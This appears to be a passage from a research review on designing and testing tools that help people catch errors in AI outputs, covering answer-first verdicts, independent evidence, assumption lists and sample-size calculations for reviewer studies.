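People should record a verdict on the AI's first output before the steering controls unlock. This is an inference from one experiment, where cognitive forcing, which includes making people answer before they see the AI's advice, raised the catch rate. The tool should hide the verdict from the AI, because when clinicians pasted in their diagnoses before asking for a second opinion, the AI's list matched theirs far more often.

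The first output should stay on the screen after the user changes it, because people can't learn anything from a changed answer if they have forgotten the original. This recommendation is an inference. The model should not see its first output, though, because one model never changed its answer when it could see its earlier one and received no advice. A re-query should therefore go to a fresh copy of the model, which participants in Bowman and colleagues' study got by resetting the chat.

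A control should return evidence that the same model didn't write. When the manager asks about the cooling, she should get the relevant page of the equipment manual along with any new paragraph from the AI. Researchers have tested showing sources in AI search and quoted evidence to fact-checkers, and both helped people tell correct AI output from incorrect output. But the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests that evidence may not help someone who has already read the AI's conclusion. Jain and colleagues' raters did better with evidence alone than when they also saw the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Where the task allows, the tool should show the evidence before the AI's conclusion.

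It should also list what the AI assumed and what it could not find. Tests of this rule have had mixed results. A list of assumptions seemed to help people check an agent's work in one study but not in the next, and questions about an AI's assumptions had no clear advantage over no questions. The rule is still worth keeping because missing evidence is hard to notice, as the judges with a single adviser found. The agent's list may leave out the same things as its answer, so someone else, or at least a different model, should check it. This last point is inferred.

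Finally, the tool should show alternatives that the user hasn't tried. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave half the participants arguments for both answers before the chat. Those participants were more accurate when the model was wrong, although this comparison was exploratory and their overall gain in accuracy was not significant. Jain and colleagues' opposing analyses made no difference, so the evidence for showing opposing arguments is mixed. The designers of the pathology search tool suggested pointing out untried refinements, but the benefit of doing so is inferred rather than tested. For example, a tool could tell the manager that all her questions so far have been about normal operation and none about a power cut.

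### How to test a steering control

A test of steering controls should use work that experts can score but reviewers can't redo. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to a tool with no controls, one with only inspection controls, or one with both inspection and steering controls. All reviewers would start from the same AI outputs. Researchers need the version with no controls to tell whether a control helped or people would have found the errors by reading. They need the inspection version to avoid crediting steering with a benefit that came from seeing the sources.

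The test should include both planted errors and errors the model made itself, which experts have to find beforehand. Researchers should report the results for each kind separately, because people may spot planted errors more easily than mistakes the model is prone to make. If the model is later trained on reviewers' approval, researchers should collect new errors made by the model and repeat the test.

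Reviewers judge the first output and rate their confidence before they use a steering control. After using it, they judge the same output again and then the final version. Researchers can then tell whether the control changed reviewers' minds about the error or only improved the final version.

The report should give the catch rate and false alarm rate separately, and compare final accuracy with the accuracy reviewers would have had by accepting every output. It should also give how confident reviewers were when they were wrong, but this average can mislead. If a control helps people catch the errors they were already unsure about, the errors they still miss will be the ones they felt sure about, so the average will rise even if nobody has become more confident. Comparing each person's confidence rating for the same output before and after steering avoids this problem.

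Sample size depends mainly on how many wrong outputs people judge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of verdicts on wrong outputs in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two products measure how much verdicts vary at each catch rate. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the catch rates, halving that difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. By the same formula, the agent study, with 24 wrong results per condition, could reliably have detected only a very large improvement, from 54% to about 88%.

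This calculation assumes that verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same person tend to be alike because some people are more careful or suspicious than others. If each person judges m wrong outputs, and r is the correlation between one person's verdicts, researchers have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r. The table assumes r = 0.1 until a pilot study provides a better figure.

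| Wrong outputs per person | Verdicts on wrong outputs, per condition | People per condition | Outputs each person checks if 1 in 5 is wrong | If 1 in 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 495 | 99 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 671 | 68 | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 52 | 100 | 400 |

Giving each person more work reduces the number of people but increases the total number of verdicts. The mistakes also have to vary, because if all 353 verdicts were about the same ten mistakes, the result might hold only for those ten.

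The last two columns show why researchers often make half the outputs wrong. At a realistic rate of 1 in 20, a reviewer must check 200 outputs to judge ten wrong ones, which might take weeks if each is a long report. A practical compromise is to measure the catch rate precisely with 1 output in 5 wrong, then run a smaller study at the rate expected in use to see whether people become less watchful when errors are rare. Researchers shouldn't tell reviewers the error rate in either study unless reviewers would know it in the real job.
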